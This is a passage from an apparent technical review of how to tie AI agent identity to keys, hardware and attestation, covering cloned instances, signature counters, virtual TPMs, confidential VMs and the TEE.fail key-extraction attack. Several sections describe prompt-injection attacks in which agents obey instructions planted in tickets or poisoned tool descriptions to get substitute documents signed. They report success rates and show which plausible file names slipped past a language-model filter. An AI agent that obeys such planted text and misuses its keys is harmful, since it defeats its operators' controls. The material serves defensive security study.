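An exact copy of the program has the same commitment and can produce equally valid proofs. Under BAID's definition, A and B are one agent. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who may have stolen keys and may control the machine. They analyse substituted code, replayed proofs, forged outside data and false identities, but not the copying of the program and key together.

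BAID also checks the user's face, which a copier presumably cannot take. The agent converts a camera image into a list of 128 numbers, **v**₁, and compares it with a stored template, **v**₂. It then proves that

(**v**₁ · **v**₂) / (‖**v**₁‖ ‖**v**₂‖) ≥ *τ*,

which means that the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The proof reveals neither list.

The template is in the agent's configuration file, so anyone who copies the agent also copies the template. The formula proves only that the two lists are similar, not that a camera has just recorded one of them. An attacker who controls the machine, as the threat model allows, could perhaps satisfy the formula without Dana being there by comparing the template with itself, which gives the maximum score of 1. Lin and colleagues measured how long the face proof takes, but not how well it withstands a false camera input. Even if the service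 could trust the camera, the check would show only that Dana was present at one of the copies, because her face would unlock either A or B.

BAID's proofs form a chain in which each one verifies the one before, so nobody can skip or reorder steps. But if somebody copies the agent after step 10, each copy can produce its own valid step 11. A relying party that sees only one branch cannot tell that the other exists. To detect the split, it needs a shared record of the latest step. Suzuki's blockchain keeps such a record, but BAID's registry of identifiers does not.

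### A snapshot taken in mid-task

So far, the firm's rules have defined A as the real instance and B as the copy, but a snapshot can remove even that distinction.

Suppose Dana orders release 4.2 and A starts the final tests. At 14:00 the cluster saves a snapshot of A's complete state, including its memory and private key. At 14:05 A loses its network connection and appears to have crashed, so an administrator restores the snapshot on another machine. When the connection returns, the firm has two instances, A1 on the old machine and A2 on the new one. Both have the record of Dana's order, are about to carry it out, and sign with the same key.

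Nothing in either instance can settle which one has the authority. The cluster's records show that A1 ran first, but that doesn't settle it either, because the administrator restored A2 to take over. Letting both keep the authority is risky. Publishing the same file twice may do little harm, but if both instances have an order to pay a supplier in memory, they could pay the supplier twice.

Under another rule, the first copy to act wins. Suzuki tested this by submitting two nearly identical updates that started from the same recorded state. The blockchain accepted the first to arrive and rejected the second because the recorded state had changed. The rule also allows honest restarts. Suzuki's agent had to resume twice during the 2.36-day run, and each time it continued from the last recorded state. The rule guarantees that at most one copy continues from any given point, but not that it is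 the right one. A thief who restored A2 would win by reaching the network first.

Sharif's rule about the issuer's consent suggests a stricter answer, that the restored instance needs a new identity before it can act. But the issuer cannot just send a new key to "A", because A1 and A2 can both answer to that name. The firm would have to do the following.

1. Revoke the shared key, so that neither instance can publish.
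2. Choose one instance and stop the other, using the cluster's own controls.
3. Give the chosen instance a new key through those same controls, without relying on any message signed with the old key.
4. Have that instance ask the publishing service whether release 4.2 is already out, since A2 has no memory of anything A1 did after 14:00.

The new key needs fresh randomness from outside the snapshot. If both copies generated a key from the same saved state of a random-number generator, they could produce the same key again. Suzuki similarly concludes that recovering from a stolen key requires new randomness and a form of authorisation that the old key's holder doesn't have.

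For high-risk commands, the safest rule is to revoke both copies' authority until the firm grants it again. This interrupts the work, and it works only if the firm knows about the second copy. An automatic restore can trigger the revocation, but a thief who takes a snapshot will not tell the firm.

### Counting signatures

A signature counter can sometimes reveal a copy that nobody knew about. The best-known version is in Web Authentication (WebAuthn), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signing in with passkeys. The device that holds the private key may keep a count, raise it with each signature and include it in the signed data. The server stores the last count it received. If a later signature's count is no higher, two copies of the key may be in use.

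Suppose the publishing service uses such a counter for A's key, and the last count it received was 41. If somebody then copies the key and the counter to B, the next signature from either instance will have the count 42.

| Order of events | Count sent | Count stored beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B signs first | 42 | 41 | Accepted |
| A signs next | 42 | 42 | Flagged |
| | | | |
| A signs first | 42 | 41 | Accepted |
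| B signs next | 42 | 42 | Flagged |
| | | | |
| Only A signs, three times | 42, 43, 44 | 41, 42, 43 | All accepted |

The first instance to sign passes the check. If that is B, it has published a release before there is anything to detect. The alarm comes only when A next signs, which could be two weeks later at a firm that publishes every two weeks. The flagged request would also be the genuine one, so an engineer who blocked its sender would block A and leave B running. WebAuthn treats a repeated count as a warning, not proof of copying, because a faulty device or requests that arrive out of order can also cause it.

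Until B signs, the service doesn't receive a second 42 and can't detect the copy, so a thief can hold the key for months unnoticed. By the time B signs, the service's count might have reached 60, and it would flag a signature numbered 42. But the thief copied the counter along with the key, and can change it if the copy runs in ordinary software.

A changing secret works better against a silent copy. After each accepted request, the service sends A a new random value and requires it with the next request. B's secret stops working once A makes another request, because B never receives the new value. B still passes if it makes a request before A does, or if the thief can copy A's memory again.

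Passkeys that sync between devices cannot use the counter in this way, because they are meant to be copied. Suppose Dana has the same passkey on her phone and laptop, and each device keeps its own count. If the phone has reached 42 and the laptop sends 9, the server would flag the laptop even though Dana made both signatures. Synced passkeys therefore generally report a count of zero every time, and WebAuthn has the server skip the comparison when the stored and received counts are both zero. As a result, the counter cannot help a server detect a stolen copy of a synced passkey. WebAuthn also marks whether a passkey can be backed up or synced, so the publishing service could require Dana to sign her orders with one that cannot.

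## Keys that stay inside one device

A device-bound key is a private key that a chip creates and never releases. A passkey that cannot sync is one example. An AI instance can use such a key too, which makes the first premise of the copying argument false, because someone who copies A's weights, memory and files still lacks the key. But some of these chips are emulated in software, so an administrator can copy them, and even a physical chip signs for any program that has access to it.

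### How device binding works

Three kinds of hardware can hold a key that stays inside one device. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that most recent PCs contain. A secure enclave is a similar part inside the processor of a phone or laptop. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device, usually in a data centre, that holds keys for many programs. The steps for using the key are much the same for all three.

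1. A's program asks the chip for a new key pair. The chip generates it, keeps the private key and returns the public key, along with a handle, which is a number that refers to the private key but contains no part of it.
2. An administrator enrols the public key with the publishing service as A's.
3. When A asks to publish, the service sends a fresh nonce, *n*.
4. A's program passes the order *m*, the nonce and the handle to the chip. The chip computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m* ‖ *n*) and returns only *s*.
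5. The service checks *s* with the enrolled public key and retires the nonce.

If the engineers make B by copying all of A's files to another machine, B gets the handle but cannot answer the challenge, because the chip in the new machine has no matching key.

The second step is easy to get wrong because the service receives only a public key, which looks the same whether the private key is in the chip or in an ordinary file. An attacker already on A's machine at enrolment could also register their own key. The administrator therefore has to control the enrolment, or the chip has to certify that it holds the private key, which requires attestation.

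Device binding already protects ordinary web sessions on a large scale. After a person signs in, the browser keeps a cookie, and anyone who holds that cookie can use the session without signing in. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that software alone cannot reliably stop malware on a machine from stealing its cookies. Google's Chrome now creates a key pair in the TPM for each session, and the website issues only short-lived cookies. To get the next one, Chrome has to prove that it still has the key. A thief who takes the cookie to another machine can use it only until it expires.

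Chrome has offered Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) to all Windows users since April 2026. The feature has been on by default for Google Workspace customers since May, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues, who work on the project, report a significant drop in session theft but give no figures.

### What a thief can do with a stolen token

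A thief can use even a short-lived cookie until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) prevents this by requiring a signature with every request. It extends OAuth, a common protocol in which one server issues access tokens and other services accept them.

Suppose a faulty program writes A's one-hour access token into a log. If it is a bearer token, anyone who reads the log before it expires can publish as A. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines an alternative called DPoP, which works as follows.

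1. When A's program requests the token, it signs a short proof with its private key. The server that issues the token ties it to the matching public key, for instance by writing a hash of that key into the token.
2. For each later request, the program signs a new proof. This contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier, a hash of the token, and a nonce if the service has supplied one.
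3. The publishing service checks the signature, confirms that the token belongs to the key that made it, and compares the proof with the request that arrived.

Someone who reads the log has the token but cannot sign a proof. If the log also contains one of A's old proofs, that proof works only at the same address and for a short time, and a service that records the identifiers of the proofs it receives will reject it.

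DPoP doesn't require a chip, though. If A's program keeps its private key in ordinary memory, anyone who copies that memory gets both the key and the token.

Even if a key never leaves a machine, signatures made with it can be used elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who uses a bank computer to sign proofs with future dates, then uses them on another machine. The proofs are accepted even though that machine doesn't have the key. Requiring each proof to include an unpredictable nonce prevents this.

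Another gap matters for high-risk commands: the proof covers the address of a request but not its body. If A sends "release 4.2" in the body, a program that handles the message after A has signed could change it to "release 4.3", and the proof would still be valid. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the standard simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. That does not help if the connection ends at a compromised gateway. The standard allows extra fields, so the firm could add a hash of the release file to each proof.

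### How common static secrets are

Many agents still use secrets that work for anyone who has them and that rarely change. The most widely cited figures on this come from security vendors that sell products for managing or finding such secrets, so they warrant some caution.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports research by the vendor Astrix on 5,205 public code repositories for Model Context Protocol servers. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. Static API keys or personal access tokens were used by 53%, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The researchers had a language model classify each project from its README file, without examining the code, and it could not identify the credential type for another 26.4%. The figures therefore describe the documented instructions for mostly popular open-source projects, not what companies run internally.

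*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab that took long-term credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which users often set in a configuration file.

Some of those files end up in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, another vendor report, counts 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for the protocol on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. The report's headline figure is 28.65 million new secrets of all kinds in 2025, up 34% in a year. But public code contributions grew 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per contribution fell slightly.

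How long the secrets keep working is perhaps more worrying. GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Anyone who copied one of these in 2022 could have used it for over three years.

### Keys that come from the silicon itself

An attacker with a laboratory might be able to read out a private key stored on a chip. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key by deriving it from tiny manufacturing differences, which exist even between chips of the same design.

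In one common type, the chip reads a block of memory cells just after it powers on, before anything is written to them. Each cell settles at 0 or 1, and small differences between its transistors usually push it the same way each time. The pattern varies a little between starts, so the chip applies error correction to derive the same key every time.

When a key is derived from a physically unclonable function (PUF), it does not exist anywhere on the chip while the power is off. Copying all the stored data to a second chip of the same model doesn't help an attacker, because the PUF on that chip produces a different pattern. This is useful for devices that a thief could take apart. It adds little protection against malicious software on a running machine, since a program that is allowed to request signatures gets them whether the key comes from storage or from a PUF.

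### When the key can be copied after all

A cloud server often runs many virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share its hardware. They usually cannot all use the server's TPM safely, so each may get a virtual TPM, a program that behaves like the chip. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in cloud virtual machines, virtual TPMs generally give weaker guarantees than physical ones and have a larger attack surface. A virtual TPM must also keep its state in software, where it can be copied like other data.

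The *vSphere Virtual TPM (vTPM) Questions & Answers* confirms that the virtual TPMs in VMware's widely used products do not use a hardware TPM for anything. VMware warns that cloning a virtual machine also copies its virtual TPM, including secrets that can identify the system. According to Broadcom's *Changing the default vTPM provisioning policy for cloning or deploying virtual machines*, the cloning menu in version 8 lets administrators copy or replace the TPM, and copying is the default.

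Suppose A has its key in a virtual TPM and the firm's engineers create B by cloning the virtual machine. If they accept the default, which copies the TPM, B can sign as A and the publishing service cannot detect it. If they replace the TPM, B starts with a blank one and must be enrolled separately, which is what the firm wants. Backups cause a similar problem because a complete backup must include the virtual TPM's state. VMware encrypts these files, so a thief also needs the encryption keys, but an administrator who restores a backup by mistake already has them.

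*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) proposes a virtual TPM that keeps no state and generates new secrets each time the machine starts. A copy of the disk therefore contains no key, but the publishing service has to enrol a new public key after every restart.

Restoring a TPM's old state can weaken a key's protection even on the original machine. A TPM may protect a key with a PIN and lock after too many wrong guesses, which works only if nobody can turn back the count of those guesses. *SvTPM* (2019) pointed out that restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine can do this. Some physical computers have the same weakness. *Hello Again* (2026) tested nine machines whose TPM runs as firmware on the main processor and stores its state outside that processor. Seven detected that someone had restored an older state, but two AMD desktops did not. The fault didn't copy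 the key off those desktops, but it removed the limit on guessing the PIN. Nine machines are too few to show how common this is.

A copy of a key can also exist outside the chip even when the chip works correctly. Firms sometimes generate a key in software and import it later, or choose a setting that permits export so they can move a service to new hardware. A chip can mark an imported key as impossible to extract, but it cannot delete the file the key was imported from. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that the strongest guarantee applies only to keys the chip generated itself.

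If instances A and B run on one machine and can both use the same TPM key, B can sign as A without copying the key, and the service cannot tell their signatures apart. Each instance needs its own key, and the operating system has to prevent B from using A's.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, suggests telling relying parties how well a key is protected, using four assurance levels.

| Level | Where the key is | What remains possible |
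|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In software | Anyone who can read the file or memory can copy the key |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | An attacker who controls the operating system could probably obtain or imitate the credential |
| AL2 | In dedicated hardware, such as a TPM | The key stays put, but other software on the machine may be able to use it |
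| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code | An attacker needs a flaw in that environment, or has to influence the agent through what it reads |

The last column is an interpretation, and the design has no full implementation yet. Using these levels, Dana's firm could require AL2 and human approval for every release. It would still have to check that "TPM" means a physical TPM, since virtual TPMs offer programs the same functions.

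### A valid signature for the wrong request

The main limit, even with the best hardware, is that a valid signature proves somebody used A's key on this order, but not that A's program made the request or that Dana wanted it. The chip receives a key handle and some data, and returns *s* = Sign(private key, *m* ‖ *n*). This signature does not depend on which program sent the data or why.

This makes the chip a confused deputy. It has authority because the publishing service accepts its signatures, and it signs for anyone who can reach it. The wrong request can come from three places.

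- **Malware in A's program.** Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run code there cannot export a hardware key, but can still have it sign new proofs for as long as the program is online.
- **Another program on the same machine.** Ganesan's design signs only for processes that it started itself. But most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check.
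- **A itself.** If A reads a planted instruction in a support ticket and obeys it, the request comes from the right instance on the right machine, so even perfect proof of the process would not stop it.

Hardware still helps in all three cases. A thief with a copied key file can sign from anywhere until somebody revokes the key. An attacker who can only ask the chip for signatures can't get any more once the firm disconnects the machine, provided the service uses fresh nonces. Before then, though, the attacker may need only one signature to issue a high-risk command.

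### A test with signing agents

Sambrook and Sovio, of Huawei, tried to measure how much of this problem hardware solves. In their study, an AI agent could ask a hardware keystore to sign documents. They treated the agent as untrusted. It might obey malicious instructions that attackers had planted in documents it read or in the descriptions of its tools, invent requests that nobody made, or run in a host that had forged its session. The threat model excluded a compromised operating-system kernel and physical attacks on the chip.

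A request had to pass through five layers.

1. **Registration.** Only agents and keystores that the operator has registered can open a session, and each registration lists what the agent may do.
2. **Session.** Each turn of a conversation gets an encrypted token with a time limit, a limit on signatures, and the user's exact request. The system records that request before the agent reads anything from outside.
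3. **Fixed rules.** Ordinary software checks the tool, the number of signatures and the hash of the document. It also flags sessions in which the agent has read outside content.
4. **Language-model filter.** A second model compares the user's request with the proposed action. It sees details such as the file's name and size, but not its contents.
5. **Hardware.** The keystore signs without releasing the private key.

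The hash in the third layer provides most of the protection. Before the agent starts, the operator computes *h* = H(*m*) for the document *m* that the agent is to sign, and registers *h* through a channel that the agent cannot use. When the agent submits a document *m*′, the software signs it only if H(*m*′) = *h*. If Dana registers the hash of the finished file for release 4.2, A cannot get a different file signed, whatever it reads afterwards.

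The main test used three models that tended to follow planted instructions: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| What the attacker wanted | Comparison set-up | Attacks that worked there | With all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature on a different document | Keystore, other layers off | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| A signature on another document before the main task | Keystore, other layers off | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
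| The private key itself | Key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| All attacks | Mixed | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 (0%) |

The headline fall from 18.1% to 0% combines two different comparisons. Moving the key from an ordinary file to a hardware keystore stopped the agent from reading it. But with the other layers off, 18 of 108 attempts to misuse the key still succeeded, because the keystore did not solve the confused deputy problem, in which an agent is tricked into misusing a key it is allowed to use.

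The zeros also differ from a low attack rate in a test of model behaviour, because a changed document has a different hash and the software rejects it every time, however persuasive the planted text is. Repeating the trial mainly checks that the code works. The 18.1% is less reliable. The researchers told the agents to follow all instructions, which probably raised it, and they left out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, on which only 1 of 48 attacks succeeded. Including that model would lower the figure to about 14%.

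The injection tests used SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore but has no resistance to tampering. The researchers also ran their software on a physical TPM, where it worked but was much slower, taking about a third of a second per signature. When 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 requests failed because the session expired or reached its limits while they waited. Such delays hardly matter to a firm that publishes every two weeks, but they could lead a busier one to move its keys back into software.

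The layers also protect only the requests that pass through them. Programs such as Git can get signatures directly from a keystore, so an agent that can run Git with the same key could bypass every check. Sambrook and Sovio therefore advise giving agents separate keys from the tools people use.

### When nobody can register a hash in advance

Dana can register a file's hash only if the file already exists, so she can't do this when she asks A to fix a bug and publish the result. To see whether the language-model filter covers such cases, the researchers tested it with the hash check and human approval switched off. Poisoned tool descriptions contained instructions for the agent to sign a substitute document.

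| Substitute document | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Name contains a suspicious word | 78.3% | 0% |
| Neutral name, unrelated to the requested document | 90.0% on both models | 0% on both models |
| Name resembles a later version of the requested document | 76.7% and 73.3% | 80.0% and 66.7% |
| Neutral name, but the user's request names no document | 63.3% | 66.7% |

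The first result is not very informative, because the filter had instructions to block certain words. The second shows that the filter could detect an obvious mismatch. But when the name was plausible, it blocked none of the 60 attempts. The attacks that failed presumably did so because the agent did not follow the planted instruction. The filter received only the name, which the attacker had chosen, and a few other details.

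The system's fallback is to refuse any signature without a registered hash until a person approves it. In 60 trials on two models, this reduced attack success from 86.7% and 100% to zero, even though the filter had approved every request. But no person judged those requests; the system refused them because nobody answered before the time limit. In separate tests, the test software automatically approved legitimate requests. The experiment therefore shows that the system waits for an answer, but it doesn't test whether Dana would answer correctly.

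## Attestation when hardware is shared or rented

A chip that holds a private key signs for any program that can reach it, and the publishing service can't tell from a public key whether the matching private key is in a chip. Remote attestation helps with both problems. The processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and that software can add its own public key to the statement. This works even on a rented machine, where the cloud provider's administrators control everything around the software. But the statement doesn't show who owns the machine or where it is. It can also be forged. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to one server and less than $1,000 of equipment can do so.

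### How a machine proves what it has loaded

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. The most useful kind for an agent is the confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the host's operating system and administrators cannot read it directly. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

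Attestation involves three parties. The attester is the machine that must prove its state, here the confidential virtual machine with A's program. The verifier checks the proof, and the relying party, here the publishing service, acts on the result. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the relying party may also check the proof itself.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how Intel's version works. Applied to A, the steps are as follows.

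1. When A's virtual machine starts, the processor stores a hash of its initial contents, called a measurement. As more software loads, the processor updates a second set of values, each time computing new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component). Software can add to these values but cannot set them back.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, *n*.
3. A's program generates a key pair inside the virtual machine and asks for a report. The report has a 64-byte field that the program can fill itself, and it enters *d* = H(*n* ‖ public key).
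4. An Intel program in a protected region of the same machine signs the measurements and *d* with an attestation key. A second Intel program certifies that key with another key, which it derives from secrets in the chip, and Intel has issued a certificate for this last key.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to Intel's own root certificate, recomputes *d*, and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.

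If everything matches, the verifier can encrypt a secret with the public key from the report and send it back. A firm can use this to release a key only to approved software, since an altered program would produce a different measurement and receive nothing. TPMs offer a local version called sealing, in which the TPM can hold data and release it only while the machine's measurements match an approved state (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, *PRA-TLS*, 2026).

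Dana's firm may not need to send a secret. It can enrol the public key from the report as A's key, knowing that the approved program put it there. If that program keeps the private key in its encrypted memory, the host's administrators cannot copy it by ordinary means.

### The GPU's own report

A large model does most of its computing on a graphics processor (GPU), which the main processor's measurements do not cover. Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation. Much of the design is secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from patents, talks and experiments on H100 GPUs.

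Nvidia burns an identity key into each of these GPUs during manufacture. The GPU signs its own report with a key derived from identities built into the silicon. The GPU and the Nvidia driver in the virtual machine also agree on a shared secret and use it to derive keys that encrypt the data passing between them. The GPU computes on unencrypted data in its own memory, but Gu and colleagues consider that memory hard to probe without destroying the chip, because the memory is in the same package as the GPU.

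The verifier therefore has to deal with two reports, linked by software in the virtual machine that checks the GPU's report and opens the encrypted session with the GPU. The verifier can rely on this check only because the main processor's report covers that software. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

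The slowdown depends largely on how much data crosses the connection, because the GPU itself works on unencrypted data. A model whose weights stay in GPU memory should slow down less than one that keeps moving data in and out. On the test system, a confidential virtual machine could use only one of the server's eight GPUs, which is too few for the largest models. Nvidia has since added support for several GPUs, but the researchers could not test it on their platform.

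### Shared machines

Several tenants can run confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own memory encryption key. On Intel's chips, every such virtual machine can obtain a report with the same processor identifier, which is unique to the chip. If A and a stranger's program share a server, that identifier shows that both are on it, but the service needs the measurements and the public keys to tell them apart.

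The host also decides when each virtual machine runs, and it may learn something from how the virtual machine uses memory even though it cannot read the contents. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to a research paper of that name, describes a tool that runs on the host and traces which small blocks of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. Such a trace can reveal a secret if the program's memory use depends on that secret, so AMD advises developers to use algorithms whose memory use does not depend on secrets.

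Providers can also divide one Nvidia GPU among tenants. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research that found flaws in the isolation between partitions. Partitioning also complicates identity because the identity key belongs to the whole GPU. Two tenants' reports would trace back to the same key, so a verifier could tell the partitions apart only if each report also identified its partition. A tenant who rents a whole GPU avoids this problem.

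### What a valid report shows

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software and that this software supplied particular data, such as a nonce and a public key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, distinguishes this from two claims that people often confuse with it: that the chip keeps the software's data confidential, and that a trustworthy party has physical custody of the machine.

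| Question | What a valid report shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which software? | Hashes of what the machine loaded | Whether the software has a flaw, or the model in it obeys a planted instruction |
| What kind of chip? | Certificates lead back to the manufacturer | Whether someone has extracted the signing key |
| How recent? | The nonce shows that the report is new | What has happened on the machine since |
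| Whose machine? | At most a chip identifier | The owner and the location |
| Which of several identical virtual machines? | A public key, if the software supplied one | Which of them the firm has authorised |

The last row matters most for A and B. They run the same software, so they can have the same measurements. A service that releases the publishing key to any machine with an approved measurement would then release it to both. Adding the name "A" to the measured configuration helps only if nobody else can start a virtual machine with that configuration.

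The firm can solve this by having each virtual machine generate its own key pair after it starts, and enrolling only A's public key. Attestation shows that both keys belong to approved software, and the firm's record shows which one is A's. If A restarts and loses its key, the firm has to enrol a new one.

Cloning can still defeat this if the snapshot contains a virtual TPM's key. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public register of these keys so that a verifier can spot a key that appears twice. The register would catch duplicates only if every new machine had to be listed in it.

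### Relayed reports

*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) credits Parno and colleagues with first identifying a more basic gap, which they called the cuckoo attack. A user can verify that some trusted module has measured the right software, but cannot be sure that the module is inside the machine in front of them.

Suppose the publishing service requests a report from machine X. X runs altered software and would fail the check, so it forwards the request to machine Y, which runs the approved software, and returns Y's answer. The measurements and certificates are genuine, and the nonce is fresh because Y answered this request. The report shows that an approved machine exists somewhere, but the service treats it as proof that X is that machine.

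Binding the report to the connection prevents the simplest version of this attack. If Y's report contains Y's public key and the service accepts only messages protected with that key, X can pass the messages along but cannot read or change them. But Sakurai cites a high-severity vulnerability, published in 2026, in a design that combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Somebody between the two parties could reuse one connection's binding in another and read both. Sakurai argues that designs are much stronger if the report covers the server's certificate and not only a nonce.

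Even when the proof is properly bound to the connection, it doesn't show who owns machine Y. The attacker may own it and be able to open its case. If the proof has two parts, such as a processor's report and a TPM's, an attacker can also combine genuine reports from different machines, which Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack.

### Binding a report to an owner

Proof of Cloud adds evidence from the cloud provider to evidence from the chip maker. It relies on a TPM in the server, for which the provider has issued a certificate.

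1. When the server starts, it records measurements of the host's software in the physical TPM.
2. A virtual TPM on the host creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved state. The physical TPM signs a statement that covers this key.
3. A's virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its Intel report.
4. The verifier checks that both reports contain its nonce, that the key's hash matches, that the two sets of measurements agree, and that the TPM's certificate comes from an accepted provider.

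If an attacker attaches a TPM report from another server, the key's hash does not match. Comparing measurements alone would not reveal the substitution, because two servers with the same software produce the same measurements. The provider's certificate identifies the individual server.

The design assumes that an attacker may control all of the host's software but cannot tamper with the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues justify this by arguing that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and revenue from attacking its own customers' machines than it could gain. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the provider also runs the virtual TPM, so the proof depends more on the provider's honesty. The stronger version requires renting a whole physical server with access to its TPM. Of the five cloud providers the researchers compared, only Google offered what both versions need.

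TEE Anchor uses the processor's unique identifier instead of a TPM. In current confidential-computing processors, this identifier appears in the attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation that runs a machine reads the identifier and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the report as usual, then checks that the organisation has certified the identifier. A report relayed from someone else's machine fails the second check because the organisation has not certified that machine's identifier.

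This should hold even if an attacker has extracted an attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. It fails if the attacker can physically reach one of the organisation's own machines. The certificate also remains valid if somebody sells or moves the server, until the organisation revokes it. Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its chips. AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with keys that identify the provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and new entries need a majority vote.

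Neither design distinguishes A from B. If both run on one server, they share its chip identifier and TPM certificate. Telling them apart still requires A's own public key.

Sakurai also assumes that any instance with approved software is trustworthy if its computer belongs to a trusted organisation. One known attack on attested connections steers a client to a second virtual machine with the same measurements on a different computer, and Sakurai considers this harmless if both computers belong to such an organisation. That assumption does not suit Dana's firm, where B has approved software and is in the right building but is not allowed to publish.

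### Binding an enclave to the program that uses it

The third design deals with a smaller kind of TEE, Intel's SGX, which protects a region called an enclave inside an ordinary program. Suppose A's private key is in an enclave that signs publishing orders. A report about the enclave shows that the signing code is genuine, but malware could load the same enclave and request signatures from it, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

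PRA-TLS, by Sasaki and colleagues, extends the attestation report to cover the calling program. A trusted background program (a daemon) hashes the calling program's code and combines the hash with the verifier's nonce. It also obtains a signed TPM report on the software the machine loaded at startup. The verifier compares both with approved values.

A malicious program could try to obtain this evidence from a clean machine elsewhere. To prevent that, the daemon has its own enclave. Two enclaves with the same signer can derive the same secret key, but only if they run on the same machine. The daemon's enclave encrypts the nonce with this key, and A's enclave does the same and compares the results. If they differ, A's enclave rejects the evidence because it came from another machine.

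PRA-TLS requires trust in more components than SGX does. SGX is meant to protect an enclave even from a malicious operating system, whereas PRA-TLS needs the Linux kernel and the daemon to be intact because they do the measuring. That may be acceptable on the firm's own servers, but a rented server whose host software the firm doesn't control would fall outside the design. The approved hash also covers the program's code, which A and B share.

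### What the tests of these designs measured

All three projects measured speed, but none reported testing a working system against a determined attacker. The security claims for two of the designs rest on mathematical models.

| Design | What it binds | What it has to trust | Evidence for security | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | The virtual machine to a provider's server | The provider's physical security and certificates, the chip maker, the TPM | Formal proof | About 0.6 s |
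| TEE Anchor | The chip to an organisation | The organisation's physical security, the chip maker | Reasoned argument | About 5 ms |
| PRA-TLS | The enclave to the calling program and its machine | The kernel, the daemon, the TPM, the chip maker | Automated check of a model | About 1.3 s |

Rezabek and colleagues timed each operation 500 times. On Google's cloud, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its report, comparing the measurements took 0.2 seconds, and Intel's attestation took 0.05 seconds, for a total of about 0.6 seconds. On a local physical server, Intel's attestation took about 1.1 seconds, and a physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds to produce its report. The stronger version could take closer to two seconds if the steps run one after another.

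Sakurai ran each measurement at least 200 times. The extra check added 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, which was 36% of the time the ordinary check took on the same machine. On SGX it added 5.5 milliseconds, which was only 4.5% of the ordinary check's time because that check included a call to a remote service. Sakurai could test the prototype's support for Arm's design only in emulation because no suitable hardware was available.

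PRA-TLS raised the median time to set up a connection from 2.758 milliseconds for a plain connection to 1,301 milliseconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown because the plain connection used a ready-made certificate, while PRA-TLS generated a new one each time, which took about 173 milliseconds. The team also checked a model of the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for possible attacks, and found no successful replay, forgery or relay. The model left out the enclave's own attestation and assumed perfect cryptography, so the result provides little evidence about bugs in the code.

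These delays would matter mainly to a firm that opened a new attested connection for every small tool call.

### TEE.fail

All of this depends on the attestation key staying in the chip. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail that can extract the key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the attack requires physical access to a server and uses equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier researchers had estimated the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

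The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as trusted and fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a report with any measurements they chose for software running without protection. They also extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors, which include a newer defence against related software attacks.

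The researchers could use forged processor reports to present another computer's genuine Nvidia report as their own, so they did not need to break the GPU. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running workloads with no TEE protection, including a web interface for a language model. The GPU's report was valid, but the software that should have linked it to the machine could differ from the software described in the forged processor report.

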